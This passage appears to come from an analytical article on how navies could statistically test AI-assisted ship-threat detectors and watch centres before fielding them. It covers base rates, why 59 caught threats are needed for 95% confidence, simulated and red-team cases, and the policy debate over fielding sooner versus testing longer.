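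Directive 3000.09 is a reasonable model for such a test, even where it does not apply. It requires realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, monitoring after a weapon enters service, and retesting when the system or its surroundings change. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, recommends the directive as the baseline for testing the most advanced AI models. It also proposes approving a model separately for each use, based on its measured accuracy in that use. A chatbot that translates port notices well would still need a separate test before it was used to identify cargo.

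The test also needs a realistic base rate. If half of the test tracks were threats, the same detector would have a precision of 99% instead of 4%. The analysts would probably do better too, because people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Testers can avoid both distortions by hiding a few threat cases in ordinary traffic and not telling the analysts which day they will appear. They should insert the cases into the sensor data rather than the alert queue, so that the test includes threats the detector misses.

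False alarms are easy to count because harmless traffic is plentiful. From a single day with 20,000 tracks, testers could estimate a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.14 percentage points, if the tracks were independent. They would need a longer trial to cover winter ice, fishing seasons and storms. Missed threats are much harder to measure because threats are so rare. A developer can therefore offer a precise false-alarm rate but almost no evidence about misses.

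Testers should repeat the trial with degraded sensors, for example with false AIS positions or without radar. In the earlier spoofing example, the precision of the alerts that analysts accepted fell from 29% to 8%, although their procedure had not changed. An average over days with normal and degraded sensors would hide this drop.

### Why it takes 59 threats

Suppose a navy wants to show with 95% confidence that its watch centre misses fewer than 5% of threats. If the centre really missed 5%, it would catch each threat with a probability of 0.95, and it would catch n independent threats in a row with a probability of

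0.95ⁿ

The navy needs enough cases that the probability of such a lucky run is at most 5%. The probability is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so the centre has to catch 59 threats out of 59.

Even a good centre would find this test hard to pass. One that misses only 2% of threats would have a 30% chance of catching all 59. The navy could allow a few misses and keep the same confidence, but it would then need to test more cases.

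| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a centre with a true miss rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The navy has to set the number of allowed misses before the test. If it runs 59 cases, sees one miss and then adds 34 more to reach 93, it gives the centre a second chance to pass, which the calculation does not account for.

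Defence rarely has anything like 59 real cases. The Baltic incidents listed earlier number about four, if the damage to two cables in November 2024 counts as one. A system that had caught all four could still miss up to 53% of similar attacks, at the same level of confidence. Armed forces also keep many incidents secret, even from each other, and often cannot establish whether an incident was deliberate.

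The cases must be independent as well. Fifty-nine recordings of the same ship dragging the same anchor provide little more evidence than one. PRODIGAL's red team planted 54 cases based on 28 scenarios. If all cases from one scenario succeeded or failed together, they would count as only 28 independent cases, and detecting every one would only rule out a miss rate above about 10%.

A separate claim about each condition needs a separate set of cases. To show the same result separately for normal conditions, AIS spoofing and operation without radar, the navy would need 59 cases of each, or 177 in total, with no miss. If it tested only 20 cases in each condition, it could make that claim about the mixture but not about spoofing alone.

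### What simulated cases can replace

Testers can compensate for a shortage of real threats by inserting simulated ones into real traffic. They can vary the weather, ship type and sensor coverage, and rerun the same cases after each change to the detector. Analysts see the simulated threats among real harmless alerts, so the workload and base rate can be realistic.

The 95% confidence applies only to threats like the simulated ones. In the Baltic study by Oliva and colleagues, for example, the artificial suspicious ships sped up near cables, whereas a ship dragging an anchor slows down. A centre that caught 59 of these artificial ships would have shown that it can detect ships speeding up, which is the wrong behaviour. Adding more simulated cases with the same error would not help.

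Simulated tracks also lack the evidence an analyst would look for outside the detector. If a track exists only in a database, a patrol aircraft will find empty sea, and no port office can confirm the ship's booking. Testers can write the aircraft's report and the port's reply in advance, but they then decide how easy the case is. An exercise with real ships, such as the *William Butler Yeats* trial, provides genuine radar echoes and radio calls. It costs far more per case, so a sensible test might use many simulated cases and check a few of them at sea.

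Adversarial testing, by contrast, looks for weaknesses. The testers watch which tracks raise alerts and adjust their next attempt, so their cases are neither independent nor typical, and the 59-case calculation does not apply. Getting a ship past the watch centre exposes a weakness to fix, but failing to do so does not show that there are none, because the testers may have run out of time.

The test also takes up analysts' time, though not a prohibitive amount. In a queue where 9 of 209 alerts are real, 59 threats come with about 1,310 false alarms. At ten minutes per alert, the test takes nearly 230 hours, or about seven days for four analysts on eight-hour shifts. In a centre where only one alert in 10,000 is real, the same test would take almost 100,000 hours. Testers there would have to use a higher share of threats and accept that the analysts may be more alert than usual.

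A test result applies to the version the navy tested. It can go out of date if the detector is retrained, a language model is replaced or shipping routes change. Repeating the full test every month would occupy four analysts for about a quarter of their time. Inserting five test threats a month would take less of their time and add up to 60 threats in a year. This gives good evidence about a stable system but not about one that changes every 30 days, because each version would have been tested on only about five threats. A sudden run of misses would still be a reason to investigate.

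### Fielding sooner or testing longer

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also harms people. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who calls barriers in areas such as testing "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". His memorandum of 28 September 2026 on defence against drones applies this idea. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive legal review.

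The watch centre example supports part of this argument. Without a detector, analysts who check 100 random tracks a day find one threat every 20 days. With the detector, they find about four a day, even if they check only 100 of its 209 alerts at random. If the centre delayed using the detector for six months of extra testing, it would miss about 700 more threats, provided the detector works as well as the example assumes, which the centre needs some testing to know.

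In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that the Pentagon needed to remove barriers, but argue that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced models to its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would receive one about every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry warn that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators who don't know how a model fails will distrust it and stop using it. They also note that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so there is little public evidence yet that the faster approach has worked.

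They criticise NSPM-11 for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. The first criticism is only partly right, because the White House ordered the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, by 3 October. It did not guarantee that anyone would have the staff to apply these methods, which may be classified.

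How much testing software needs before it is used depends on what it can do when it is wrong. A detector that only adds alerts to the existing checks wastes analysts' time with its errors, a real but usually reversible harm. A language model that closes alerts can hide a real threat, and one that writes reports can give a commander false information. The drone memorandum allows interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. A navy could field a ship detector early on the same basis, provided that analysts keep their other sources and the approval expires on a fixed date. The navy should not let the software close alerts or send out reports by itself until it has passed a test for that use.
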